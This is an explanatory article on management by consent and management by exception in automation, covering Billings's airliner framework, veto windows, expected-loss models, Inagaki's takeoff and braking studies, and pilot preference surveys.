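# Management by consent and management by exception in automated systems

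## Two ways to leave a person in charge of a machine's action

Management by consent and management by exception are two ways of sharing authority between a person and an automated system that is technically capable of acting alone. Under management by consent, the automation proposes an action and carries it out only after the operator approves. Under management by exception, the automation acts unless the operator objects. Charles Billings, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, defined both for airliners in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991). Designers of hospital software, weapons and computer programs that act on a user's behalf face the same choice, but an airliner's descent is still the easiest example to follow.

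A jet in cruise has to start down long before it reaches its destination. Its flight management system, the computer that stores the route and steers the autopilot along it, calculates where the descent should begin. Under management by consent, the computer needs the pilots' approval to start the descent, so if they do nothing, the aircraft stays at cruising altitude. Under management by exception, the computer starts the descent unless the pilots stop it. If the pilots are alert and agree with the computer, the aircraft descends at the same point under either arrangement.

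Something close to the silent case happened on October 21, 2009, when two Northwest Airlines pilots were flying an Airbus A320 from San Diego to Minneapolis. The A320 doesn't start its descent until a pilot acts. According to *A320, en-route, Denver CO USA, 2009*, an entry in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, the pilots became absorbed in conversation and failed to keep radio contact with air traffic control for well over an hour. According to the *Aviation Investigation Final Report* from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the aircraft was at 37,000 feet when the first officer acknowledged a change of radio frequency. The crew never called on the new frequency. The aircraft stayed at cruise level and flew more than 100 nautical miles past its destination before a routine question from the cabin crew about the arrival time made the pilots notice. Nobody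 was hurt. The incident is not a clear argument against management by consent, because although an automatic descent might have alerted the pilots to where they were, it would also have taken an airliner that was out of radio contact down through other traffic without a clearance.

In real cockpits, the two approaches overlap a little. According to FlyByWire's *Managed modes*, a guide to a simulated A320, the pilot selects a lower altitude and then presses the altitude knob to start the descent. X-Plane's *VNAV vs. FMS altitude*, documentation for another flight simulator, describes the Boeing pattern, in which the descent arms itself near the calculated point and the aircraft starts down, provided that the pilot has already selected a lower altitude. (Simulator guides are not aircraft manuals, and individual airliners may differ.) The Boeing pilot therefore also has to act, but can do so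 earlier. Once the crew has selected the lower altitude, the aircraft descends without further action from them; until then it stays level, as the Airbus does until the pilot presses the knob. A crew that approves a descent twenty minutes ahead relies on the traffic and weather it expects at the time, and can easily forget having approved it.

### The continuum from manual control to autonomy

Billings was writing for cockpit designers, airlines and pilots. Highly automated airliners with two pilots had been in service for ten years, and US accident rates had held level or fallen. But several accidents seemed to have resulted from the interaction between crews and their automation, and the airlines' trade association had complained that the industry lacked a scientific basis for dividing tasks between pilot and machine.

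Billings placed the pilot's possible roles on a continuum by how directly the pilot takes part. It starts with direct manual control, followed by degrees of assistance, such as hydraulic power behind the controls, and then shared control, in which computers reshape the pilot's inputs before they reach the control surfaces. When the autopilot takes over the flying, the pilot becomes a manager instead of a controller. Under management by delegation, the most hands-on form of managing, the pilot gives the autopilot a heading, altitude, speed or path, and the aircraft keeps to it unless it is unable to. Management by consent comes next, followed by management by exception. The continuum ends with autonomous operation, in which the system follows its designers' instructions and needs no attention from the pilot.

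The continuum describes individual functions better than it describes whole aircraft. Billings observed that no airliner of the time could operate entirely at either extreme, and that a pilot might well control thrust by hand while the autopilot steered. One flight can therefore use management by consent for the descent, management by exception for the route and full autonomy for some of the hydraulics.

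Under his definition of management by consent, automation that already has its goals operates on its own but "requires consent from its manager" before it begins each new phase of flight or especially critical procedure. Under management by exception, the automation can perform every action the mission requires, and does so "unless the pilot takes exception." He had in mind the flight management systems already in service, which would fly an entire trip as programmed unless the pilots entered and enabled a change. Pilots did that fairly often, mostly during descent, when air traffic control altered a route it had already cleared. By these definitions, a consent system need not be less capable than an exception system, since the same computer with the same route could run either way.

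Billings had fewer examples of management by consent to cite. The A320 would not begin a programmed descent from cruise until the pilot took an enabling action, and he knew of no earlier example in aircraft automation. He therefore had to argue for management by consent with almost no operating experience to support it.

He also stretched the term too far, suggesting that, taken to its logical conclusion, even the yaw damper of an older airplane (a device that steadies the side-to-side swing of the tail) works by consent, since the pilots can disable it. But a device that runs until somebody switches it off is managed by exception. Later usage is narrower. In *Automation Management Strategies*, a survey of airline pilots, Olson and Sarter reserved management by consent for automation that cannot act without the pilot's explicit approval.

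### What consent is for

Billings's case for consent rests on responsibility. US regulations give the pilot in command nearly unlimited authority because the pilot answers for the safety of the flight. Billings reasoned from this that a pilot must be involved in the operation to command effectively, and must be informed to be involved. The pilot must also be able to monitor the automation, so the automation has to behave predictably. Dekker, in *Human-centred automation for ATM*, an editorial on air traffic management, recalls Billings applying the same reasoning to controllers. Billings argued that people will ultimately hold the controller responsible, but cannot hold the controller responsible for something over which the controller lacks full authority.

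Asking for consent helps with several of these steps by keeping pilots involved, making them aware of what the system is about to do, and giving them a moment to intervene if the action looks wrong. Billings worried most about keeping pilots involved. Crews could fly for long periods with very little to do, and even capable, motivated pilots get tired or start thinking about their problems at home. Giving them small tasks to prove they are awake would fail, because pilots resent such tasks and find ways around them. Any task a designer gives the crew must be relevant to the flight, and the crew must be able to see that it is. Enabling each new phase of flight seemed to him to meet this requirement.

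Air traffic control was moving toward digital links that could send a new route straight to the aircraft's computer. Billings thought one safeguard was to require the pilot's active consent here too, before the aircraft carried out any such change. He applied the same idea to artificial intelligence, which he found exciting and promising, though he thought nobody yet understood its limits. He expected "smart" systems that gave advice or made decisions to need a long period of close monitoring, and requiring consent was one way to provide it.

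All this depends on his condition that the consent be informed. He added that researchers still had to find out how to obtain consent without its becoming perfunctory. Consent is informed when the operator has checked what the automation will do and could have refused, and perfunctory when the operator approves the action without checking it. A pilot who has compared the proposed descent with the clearance, the weather and the terrain presses the same knob as a pilot who presses it only because it is time to, so a log of approvals is very weak evidence of how much checking went on.

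Billings had some practical ideas for keeping the pilot's consent informed. The system could show the pilot the consequences of a clearance before the pilot accepted it. Pilots could also negotiate part of a clearance with controllers, such as one altitude, instead of having to accept or refuse all of it. This second suggestion deserves more attention than it usually gets, because an operator who can only accept or reject a whole package will tend to accept one that contains a bad item. The hardest case is decision-making systems, for which Billings most wanted consent. He warned that a poor decision by such a system may be much harder to notice than a fault in a pump or a valve. The pilot may have to redo the reasoning to find the error, in which case the machine has saved no work.

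In *Human-Centered Aviation Automation*, Billings (1996) widened his earlier work to cover air traffic management as well as the cockpit. He linked many incidents and a few serious accidents to the complexity, autonomy, coupling and opacity of automation. Opacity here means that operators get too little feedback about what the system is doing. In a 1997 book, he predicted similar trouble in air traffic management as it became more automated, and noted that other fast-changing fields had the same problems. Opacity is bad for management by consent because a pilot who cannot see where an action leads has nothing to check. It is at least as bad for management by exception, because the pilot first has to notice that there is something to object to.

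In either case, the operator needs situation awareness, which means knowing the system's present state and what it will do next. Automation can gradually reduce this awareness. Billings feared that more information, complexity and automatic operation would together isolate pilots from the aircraft they were supposed to command.

Consent can easily become perfunctory through automation bias, which means accepting a machine's advice or action instead of checking the evidence oneself. In one accident that Billings summarized, a Scandinavian Airlines DC-10 landed at New York in 1984 about 50 knots too fast. The crew had left the speed to an automatic throttle that had been unreliable for roughly a month, even though they had three indications of the excess speed in front of them. The aircraft ended up in the water beyond the runway.

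Complacency means monitoring a usually reliable machine too little to catch its failures. It is a particular problem for management by exception, because an operator who has stopped watching cannot object. Billings told designers to assume that pilots will rely on reliable automation, "because they will." In 1987 a Northwest crew took off from Detroit without extending the flaps and slats. The crew should have checked them, and the warning system meant to catch the omission did not work. The crash killed 154 people. Billings thought years of dependable warnings may have changed how crews approached their own checks, making the backup warning system their main defense.

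### Where the word "exception" comes from

The exception principle predates the autopilot and was devised for factory managers. Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer who reorganized factories around timed and standardized work, listed it in the index of *Shop Management* (1903), a paper for the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. In the 1911 book edition, Taylor describes the sad sight of a manager "swamped at his desk with an ocean of letters and reports," who thinks he must initial or stamp every one and believes that this keeps him in close touch with the business. Taylor recommended that an assistant first go through condensed reports and mark whatever departs from past averages or standards, including both especially good and especially bad results. The manager could then take in the state of the works in a few minutes and spend the rest of the day on policy.

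The man with the stamp is giving perfunctory consent. He also has what people now call consent fatigue, which means he checks less carefully as approval requests become frequent and nearly always harmless. Management by exception therefore began as a remedy for the same weakness that Billings would see in management by consent eighty years later. Taylor's remedy, however, made the manager depend on the assistant to recognize exceptions.

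In *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), Dekker and Woods trace the idea from Taylor and his contemporaries through quality control and the monitoring of financial ratios to the 1970s, when engineers began to describe operators as supervisors of automated subsystems and a computer could do the assistant's job. They quote the human-factors researcher Earl Wiener, who in 1988 stated the principle in almost Taylor's terms: while things are going to plan, "leave the managers alone," and have lower-level managers or computers flag whatever needs their attention.

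Dekker and Woods, who tested the idea with air traffic controllers, object that it takes for granted the hard part, which is deciding what counts as an exception. They define an anomaly as a departure of the process from the standard or from what people expected, and an exception as a judgment about how well others are handling the situation. Two aircraft on converging paths are an anomaly. If both crews have seen each other and are already turning, the controller may have nothing to do. If the crews have misunderstood each other, there is an exception, even though the aircraft may be just as far apart. A computer can sound an alarm when the distance falls below a set figure, but judging whether the crews are coping is much harder to automate.

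The meaning of "exception" also changed as the idea moved to the cockpit, which causes some confusion. For Taylor and Wiener, an exception is an unusual fact that somebody brings to the manager, whereas Billings's pilot *takes* exception, meaning that the pilot objects. Taylor's manager could wait for an assistant to report an exception. Billings's pilot may have to object to an action that the computer treats as routine, such as a descent that begins exactly where it was programmed to, but with a thunderstorm below. The computer has no unusual reading to flag, so the pilot has to notice the problem unaided.

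### Stopping an action before it starts, and after

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, placed the two arrangements next to each other on a scale of ten levels of automation. In the version printed in the US National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it allows the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution." At level 7 it acts automatically and then informs the human.

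Level 6 includes a set period for objecting, which Billings's definition of management by exception leaves out. This period, the veto window, is the time between the automation's announcement of an action and its execution, during which the operator can stop it. An override, by contrast, stops or reverses an automated action that has already begun. Billings's wording covers both, since a pilot can take exception by canceling a descent in advance or by leveling off halfway down. A designer could therefore describe a system as management by exception even if it gives no announcement or veto window and the operator can only interrupt an action after it starts.

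A pilot who vetoes a descent stays at 37,000 feet. A pilot who overrides it a little later might level off at 35,000 and climb back, having wasted some fuel and passed through altitudes where the aircraft had no clearance to be and another aircraft might have been flying. With other actions, an override undoes far less, or nothing. A nurse can stop an infusion pump partway through a dose, but the drug already in the patient stays there. If an action finishes as soon as it starts, the operator can stop it only during the veto window.

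Both kinds of stopping depend on what the machine's designers permit. The National Research Council, drawing on work by Nadine Sarter and David Woods, distinguishes the autonomy of automation from its authority. Autonomous automation carries out many operations after a single instruction. Automation has authority to the extent that the operator cannot override it. For example, the A320 limits extreme maneuvers, and pilots can escape those limits only by turning off some of the flight control computers. Management by exception is supposed to give the system a great deal of autonomy and hardly any authority, but if the time allowed for a veto is too short, the operator cannot override the system in practice.

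How highly a task should be automated depends partly on how predictable its consequences are. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) compares two tasks a computer might do for a controller. Handing an aircraft over to the next controller carries little risk and has predictable results. Sending an instruction to the aircraft has a less certain result, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly. The Council concluded that tasks with more uncertainty should stay at the lower levels of automation. In a choice between levels 5 and 6, that means level 5, where the computer waits for the controller's approval.

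## How long a veto window should be, and when silence should mean no

The National Research Council preferred approval to a timed veto for tasks with uncertain results. But uncertainty alone can't settle the choice, because not acting can also do harm. An aircraft that stays at cruising altitude may run out of room to descend, and a patient whose infusion never starts goes without the drug. A designer has to weigh the harm from carrying out wrong actions against the harm from withholding right ones, and allow for the chance that the operator won't finish checking in time. This report's own model, below, does this with as few quantities as possible.

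Suppose the automation proposes an action that is right (it should go ahead in the circumstances) with probability q. The operator has a window of W seconds and finishes checking the action in that time with probability F(W), or F for short. An operator who finishes approves a right action with probability a and rejects a wrong one with probability d. A wrong action that goes ahead causes a loss of Cw, and a right action that doesn't go ahead causes a loss of Cm. To keep the comparison fair, assume that under management by consent the proposal lapses when the window closes. (Many real systems let the request wait, in which case a late approval causes some delay instead of the full loss Cm.) Assume for now that an operator under consent never approves anything without checking it.

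If the operator finishes the check, the two arrangements lead to the same result, since somebody who has reached a decision can press a button to approve or to veto with about equal ease. The expected loss on a checked action is q(1 − a)Cm + (1 − q)(1 − d)Cw either way. If the operator doesn't finish, management by consent blocks the action, for an expected loss of q·Cm, while management by exception lets it go ahead, for an expected loss of (1 − q)Cw. Unchecked actions make up a share 1 − F of the total, so:

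Loss under exception − loss under consent = (1 − F) × [(1 − q)Cw − q·Cm]

A positive difference favors consent. The choice between the arrangements matters only for actions that nobody has checked, and exception is better when Cw/Cm is below q/(1 − q), the odds that a proposal is right. The operator's skill, a and d, greatly affects how well either arrangement performs, but it drops out of the difference and so doesn't affect which performs better.

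Suppose automation is right 95 percent of the time, the operator finishes 60 percent of the checks, and each right action that doesn't happen causes a loss of 10. The break-even ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19, so consent is better only if a wrong action causes a loss of more than 190. If that loss is 100, the expected loss per action under exception minus that under consent is 0.4 × (5 − 9.5) = −1.8, so silence should mean yes. Silence should mean no if the loss is 1,000, because the difference is then 0.4 × (50 − 9.5) = +16.2.

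F only scales the difference between the two arrangements. A longer window shrinks that difference, to zero if the operator always finishes. Which arrangement is better can change with the reliability of the automation, but not with the length of the window. At 99 percent reliability the break-even ratio is 99, so the two arrangements are nearly equal for an action that does a hundred times as much harm when wrong as when missed.

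Even as a system's record improves, the choice between consent and exception should depend on the reliability of the unchecked proposals, which may be worse than the average. Difficult cases take longer to check, and the automation probably also gets them wrong most often. Suppose the operator finishes checking 70 percent of right actions but only 30 percent of wrong ones. The break-even ratio then falls from 19 to about 8, and consent becomes the better choice even where a wrong action causes a loss of only 100, although the overall success rate alone would favor exception.

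### What perfunctory consent costs

If the operator instead approves every action without checking, all the wrong ones go through, and with Cw at 1,000 the average loss is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 per action. Management by exception does better if the operator makes any use of the window. Suppose F is 0.6 as before, and the operator catches 80 percent of the wrong actions that get checked (d = 0.8) and never blocks a right one (a = 1). Wrong actions that get past a check then add 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 6 to the average loss, and unchecked ones add 0.4 × 50 = 20, for a total of 26 per action.

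If the operator approves only actions they have checked, management by consent would produce a loss of 9.8 on the same figures, made up of the same 6 plus 3.8 for right actions that lapse. Management by consent can therefore be much better or much worse than management by exception, depending on whether the operator checks. If an operator approves some requests by reflex and the rest only after checking them, consent loses its advantage once reflex approvals exceed about 40 percent of all requests. At 100 percent, it amounts to management by exception without a veto window.

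In this example, refusing every proposal would cost 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, slightly less than properly informed consent. For the automation to be worth running, the operator would need to catch more than 81 percent of the wrong actions submitted for approval, and this operator catches only 80 percent. Requiring approval can keep an unchecked action from going ahead, but it doesn't prevent a serious error that the operator reviews and fails to recognize.

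### The length of the window

Under management by exception, the designer also has to choose W. A longer window allows more checks to finish but delays the actions. Suppose each second of delay costs k, and that the operator never vetoes a right action. Suppose also that checking times follow an exponential distribution with mean τ (the Greek letter tau), so that an unfinished check is as likely to finish in the next second as it was in any earlier one. The mean has to include the time it takes to notice the announcement, since the clock is already running. The share of checks that finish is then F(W) = 1 − e^(−W/τ), and the expected loss per action is:

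(1 − q)Cw × [1 − d·F(W)] + kW

Another second of waiting costs k and saves (1 − q)d·Cw·e^(−W/τ)/τ, because it gives the operator a little more chance of catching a wrong action. The saving shrinks as the window lengthens. The best window ends when the saving has fallen to k:

W* = τ · ln[(1 − q)d·Cw/(kτ)]

If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best window is zero. With the values used above and a delay cost of 1 per second, (1 − q)d·Cw/k is 40 seconds, and the results are as follows.

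| Average checking time (τ) | Best window (W*) | Share of actions checked | Expected loss per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 10.4 s | 88% | 25.4 |
| 10 s | 13.9 s | 75% | 33.9 |
| 20 s | 13.9 s | 50% | 43.9 |
| 40 s | none | 0% | 50.0 |

In this example, the best window lengthens as the average check time rises, peaks at 14.7 seconds when the average check also takes 14.7 seconds, and then shortens. An operator who averages 20 seconds per check gets the same window as one who averages 10, but completes only half of their checks in time. For an operator who averages 40 seconds, no window is worth the delay. A veto window can therefore be the best length by this calculation and still give the operator little control.

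Cm doesn't appear in the formula because an operator who never blocks a right action never incurs it. It still affects the earlier choice between consent and exception. If a missed action cost 10, consent would be better here, and there would be no veto window to set. The table applies when missing a right action costs more than about 53, which brings the ratio of costs below 19.

Much of the delay is avoidable, because under the formula every action waits out the full window even when the operator has finished in three seconds. If the operator can release the action early, the delay lasts no longer than the check. For the operator who averages 20 seconds, the best policy is then to wait until the check is finished, and the expected loss falls from 43.9 to 30. This result depends on the exponential assumption, under which every operator finishes eventually. A real operator who has been silent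 for several minutes may have left the room, so some limit on waiting still makes sense. However, the operator can also press the release button without having checked anything.

### Takeoff, where the time runs out

An aircraft on its takeoff roll is a hard case for both arrangements. If an engine fails, the pilot must either stop on the runway or take off and return for an emergency landing. The standard rule is to stop below V1, the takeoff decision speed, and continue at or above it. V1 varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, a handbook chapter on shifting control between people and machines, points out that this rule is difficult to follow because the pilot has only one or two seconds to recognize the alert, work out what has happened, decide whether it warrants stopping, and pull back the throttles.

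Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba, modeled the decision by comparing expected losses after an engine-failure alert. In the model, the sensor can raise a false alert, and the pilot can misread the situation because a blown tire or a bird strike may produce similar symptoms. The pilot can also hesitate, unable to tell whether the alert is true. Wrong and late decisions both lead to losses that depend on the circumstances.

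Under these assumptions, Inagaki proved that neither full automation nor permanent human authority is best. The pilot should decide while the aircraft is far below V1. The computer should decide when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate. At speeds in between, the answer depends on the situation. The result is a reason not to choose one arrangement for a whole function, but it doesn't give the speed at which to switch. To set that speed, a designer would need figures for false alerts, pilot errors and the harm from overrunning a particular runway.

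The window model explains most of this pattern. Far below V1, the pilot has time to finish a check and may know something the engine sensor has not detected. Close to V1, F is nearly zero, and a veto window long enough to be useful would use up the runway. But the model leaves out that doing nothing is not neutral during a takeoff. If the crew stays silent, the aircraft keeps accelerating, which is wrong for a real engine failure just below V1 but right for one just above it. A rule that silence means no would have to specify whether silence rejects the stop or the takeoff.

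Instead of giving the pilot more time, designers can give the pilot less to work out. When a cockpit display reads "engine failure," the pilot still has to work out what to do, which is to stop before V1 and continue the takeoff after it. Inagaki proved that if pilots are to keep the decision at all times, the display has to support the decision itself, for example by showing "Go" or "Abort." In the original paper on takeoffs, published in 2000, Inagaki concluded that conventional warnings did not effectively reduce accidents from rejected takeoffs. A better display shortens τ, which is often more practical than lengthening W, but it may not be enough. According to the handbook chapter, Inagaki, Takae and Moray found in experiments published in 1999 that improving the display did not by itself make decisions as accurate as they were when authority could pass to the computer.

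The same chapter describes a simulation that compares approval and a timed veto directly. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki (2001) modeled part of an emergency procedure for a nuclear power plant with a ruptured steam generator tube, in which the operator or the computer has to shut off the coolant flow in a particular pipe. They divided the job into tasks such as commanding a valve to close and examining its state, and ran the sequence many times at levels 5, 6 and 7 of Sheridan's scale, with various reliabilities for operator and machine. Level 6, the timed veto, had the shortest expected completion time. Level 7, at which the computer acts and then informs the operator, placed the least mental workload on the operator. The best level therefore depends on whether a designer wants to minimize time or workload, and neither measure includes the expected harm from closing the wrong valve. A timed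 veto is almost bound to save time, because an operator who agrees doesn't have to do anything.

### Braking for a driver who hasn't braked

Some decisions leave no time for a veto. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, asked whether a car that detects danger should warn the driver or act by itself. These options fall on either side of consent and exception, since a warning leaves the whole action to the driver, while automatic braking starts without approval or a veto window.

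In their first example, the car ahead brakes hard and the driver does nothing. The computer first judges whether the traffic situation is unsafe and then whether the driver is braking. It can be wrong about either, and Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the two kinds of error are statistically independent. They also assume that once the computer has decided to sound the warning or apply the brakes, the equipment works. The chance of preventing an accident with a warning is then the product of three probabilities:

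P(computer detects the danger) × P(computer detects that the driver isn't braking) × P(driver responds to the warning)

For automatic braking, the last term, the share of drivers who respond in time, drops out of the formula. To use invented figures, if the computer detects 95 percent of dangerous situations and 99 percent of failures to brake, and 70 percent of drivers respond in time, the warning prevents about 66 percent of the accidents and automatic braking prevents about 94 percent. Braking prevents more accidents whatever the figures are, because the formula for warnings is the formula for braking multiplied by the fraction of drivers who respond in time.

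False alarms are equally likely with either kind of help, but an unwarranted warning annoys drivers and may make them distrust the system, whereas unwarranted emergency braking can cause a rear-end collision. The computer could make fewer such mistakes by collecting information for longer, but Inagaki and Sheridan note that a late warning leaves the driver less time to respond. The computer's sensing and the driver's checking share the same few seconds, so a longer veto window may have to start with a less reliable proposal. In the window model, q would then fall as W rises, and the formula for W*, which holds q fixed, would give too long a window.

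The other example is a driver about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. The computer can sound a warning or resist the maneuver in one of two ways. "Hard protection" ignores the driver's steering for a while. "Soft protection" stiffens the wheel slightly, and a driver who wants to continue can push through it. In theory, hard protection prevents the most accidents because it works even if the driver doesn't give up the lane change. But if the computer is wrong, only soft protection lets the driver override it.

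A computer can easily detect that somebody is pressing a brake pedal, but to detect that somebody is about to change lanes, it has to infer an intention, perhaps from glances at the mirror. Inagaki and Sheridan also doubt that one threshold for danger can suit drivers with different skills and attitudes to risk.

They conclude that transfers of authority initiated by the machine are effective and indispensable for preventing these accidents. This is well supported for emergencies in which the driver has failed to act and the computer is usually right, but less so as a general policy. Their equations give the chances of good and bad interventions separately for dangerous and safe situations, without accounting for how often each situation occurs or how serious each kind of error is. Since safe moments vastly outnumber dangerous ones on the road, even a small rate of false braking could produce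 more unwarranted stops than warranted ones.

Inagaki and Sheridan report driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai in which the computer made no mistakes. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes, even though it prevented more accidents than warnings did. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want. If so, a steering wheel that a driver can overpower may be worth some loss of protection.

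### Adding the frequency of failures

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures in a task. A designer needs each candidate's rates of misses and false alarms, the benefits and harms of correct and incorrect decisions, and the prior probability of a failure. The candidate with the higher expected value is better. The method can also compare modes of automation, and the two authors discuss criteria other than expected value.

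The prior probability of failure can determine whether a person or a machine has the lower expected loss. Suppose a missed failure carries a loss of 1,000 and a false alarm a loss of 20. The person misses 20 percent of failures and raises false alarms 1 percent of the time; the machine misses 2 percent and raises false alarms 5 percent of the time. If one case in a hundred is a failure, the machine's expected loss is about 1.2 per case and the person's is about 2.2. If one case in a thousand is a failure, the machine's expected loss is about 1.0 and the person's is only 0.4. Their error rates haven't changed, but when failures are this rare, the machine's additional false alarms outweigh its additional detections.

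The criterion requires separate error rates for the person and the machine, which are hard to obtain when the two work together. *Systems with Human Monitors* treats an automated monitor and the person it alerts as one detection system, in which both observe noisy, partly overlapping evidence. The pair's performance depends heavily on how the person's monitoring strategy interacts with the machine's alarm threshold. Designers usually set the threshold to optimize the machine's own detections and false alarms, which does not give the best overall performance. In the window model, q, F and d all depend on this threshold. Lowering it makes the machine propose more actions and err more often, and the operator may respond by checking more carefully or by ignoring the machine.

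In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) compare two versions of a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. One version engages a target only if the operator authorizes it, and the other engages unless the operator aborts. They measure the operator's causal responsibility as the share of uncertainty about the final outcome that remains once the machine's classification is known. The share is zero if the classification determines the outcome and one if the outcome is independent of it. The operator's share is the same in both versions, which at first seems to make the choice between them unimportant.

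This agrees with the window model because Douer and Meyer leave out time. Their operator always reaches a decision before pressing a button or refraining, so F is 1 and every action is checked. They acknowledge this omission and call for later work to include decision time. They also assume a rational operator who knows the machine's accuracy and has information independent of the machine's. Their finding is best read as a limiting case. Consent and exception are equivalent to the extent that operators finish their checks.

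In the same analysis, even an operator who has enough time bears less than 20 percent of the responsibility if the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets. This assumes that the operator and the designers value the possible outcomes in the same way. A sensible operator with weaker evidence will mostly defer to the machine, so a record with very few vetoes is compatible with careful supervision as well as with none. If the operator's values differ greatly from the designers', the operator has a reason to overrule even a superior machine, and the operator's share of responsibility rises considerably.

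A more recent model leaves out the harm that doing nothing can cause. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, calculate expected loss as the probability of a system failure, times the probability that the failure leads to harm at the chosen level of automation, times the average severity of the harm. They assume that the level of automation doesn't affect how often the system fails, and that harm comes only from failures that the system carries out. They score a system that requires human approval as half automated in its decision-making. But the overall level is the highest of three scores, so if operators detect failures slowly or have trouble overriding the system, the approval step doesn't lower the overall level.

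That rule sensibly guards against perfunctory consent. The assumption about harm is harder to accept for brakes, infusion pumps and other systems that can do damage by failing to act. It amounts to setting Cm to zero, so management by consent always causes less harm than management by exception, and the only argument for exception is that it saves money. Srivastava and Sah do include operating and oversight costs in a separate calculation of the best level of automation.

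Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software deployment. By one estimate, a five-minute halt and human approval for abnormal orders would have reduced the expected loss to about $74 million. The estimate assumes a 15 percent chance that the failure would still have led to harm, so it is more useful as an example of how to calculate expected loss than as evidence about approvals.

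### Whether the arrangement changes the operator

One weakness of the window model is that it uses the same F, a and d for both arrangements, as if the operator would check just as often and as well whether silence meant yes or no. Sheridan and Nadler (2006) observe in *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* that people gain nothing by watching very reliable automation with little potential for harm, such as a home heating system, until it has evidently failed. Complacency may therefore lead operators to finish fewer checks under management by exception, while consent fatigue may make them check more carelessly under management by consent. A countdown might focus the operator's attention or merely hurry the check.

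Fairly modest differences in how many checks operators finish would reverse the earlier results. If a wrong action costs 100 and operators finish 60 percent of their checks under both arrangements, exception is better by 1.8 per action. Consent would be better if having to give approval raised the share finished under consent above 81 percent, or if operators under exception became so inattentive that they finished fewer than 15 percent.

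At a cost of 1,000, consent has an advantage of 16.2, but poor checking can remove it. Suppose operators under consent still finish 60 percent of their checks, but do them so casually that they catch only 26 percent of the wrong actions instead of 80. Consent then does no better than exception with careful checks. An experiment comparing the two arrangements therefore needs to include wrong proposals and record how many the operators checked in time and how many they caught, because a count of approvals and vetoes would not show the difference.

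## What pilots say they prefer

In the late 1990s Wesley Olson, a US Air Force officer, and Nadine Sarter asked 206 airline pilots which arrangement they would prefer. They presented the results at a conference in 1998 under the title "As Long as I'm in Control . . ." and published the journal version, *Automation Management Strategies*, in 2000. The pilots' average age in each group was between 44 and 52, and many had probably learned to fly airliners before flight management computers were common.

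The survey compared management by consent, management by exception and full automation. The choice among them was likely to come up more often because aviation planners were considering "free flight," a proposal to let pilots choose their own routes and altitudes. Olson (2001) notes in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* that free flight would require automated planning and collision-avoidance aids in the cockpit.

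The pilots strongly preferred management by consent and most often gave control as the reason. They may have meant different things by that. Some may have reasoned, as Billings did, that pilots who are responsible for a flight need authority over it. Others may have wanted control because they enjoy flying or worry about the future of the job.

Pilots who want control can still use it badly. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (2001), Olson and Sarter found that pilots who flew a simulator under management by consent often missed problems in the actions they approved. The survey recorded pilots' preferences but did not test how carefully they would check one harmless clearance after another on a long day.

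### When pilots would let silence mean yes

High time pressure, high workload and low task criticality each moved the pilots toward management by exception. The window model from the previous section supports two of these shifts. If a task is not critical, a wrong action does less harm, so management by exception becomes the better choice unless the harm from missing a right action falls just as much. Time pressure can have the same effect by making a late action nearly as bad as a missed one.

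In the model, a busy pilot finishes fewer checks, which widens the gap between the two arrangements but doesn't change which is better. The pilots were probably thinking of the effort of approving actions, which the model leaves out. If the automation is right 95 percent of the time, a pilot using management by consent has to approve 19 right actions for every wrong one, while a pilot using management by exception only has to respond to the wrong one. During a busy arrival, those extra button presses compete with radio calls and checklists.

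The preference for exception under time pressure is awkward, because that is also when pilots have the least time to veto anything. Take the operator from the earlier example, who finishes 60 percent of checks and catches 80 percent of the wrong actions checked. Under exception, 52 percent of wrong actions go ahead. If time pressure cuts the share of finished checks to 20 percent, 84 percent of them go ahead. Under consent, the share of wrong actions that go ahead falls from 12 percent to 4 percent, but the share of right actions that lapse for lack of a check rises from 40 percent to 80 percent. (This assumes that the hurried pilot doesn't start approving by reflex, which is generous.)

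A pilot who chooses management by exception when in a hurry therefore gets the right actions done but lets most of the wrong ones through. That can be sensible if the automation is reliable and delay is dangerous, but it leaves the pilot with very little of the control that made management by consent attractive.

The checks that hurried pilots do finish may also be worse. Olson cites a review of research on decisions under time pressure, which found that people use less information or use it more superficially, give more weight to the sources they consider important, and tend to stick to one strategy. Olson gives the example of an American Airlines crew that accepted an unexpected straight-in approach to Cali, Colombia, in 1995. Short of time, the pilots programmed the computer to fly to the wrong radio beacon, and they took almost a minute to realize that the aircraft was heading nearly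 180 degrees off course. It later hit high ground. The pilots had entered the instruction themselves, so the accident doesn't test either arrangement, but a 30-second veto window would have closed before they noticed the error.

### Surprises and overrides

Olson and Sarter also asked the pilots about the automation they already used. It had surprised 78.2 percent of them at some time, or about 161 pilots if all 206 answered the question.

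*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) describes two kinds of conflict between pilots and automation suggested by the survey data. In a goal conflict, a clearance may be inappropriate given other constraints on the flight, or impossible, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation does less or more than the pilot expected, or does the task in an unexpected way.

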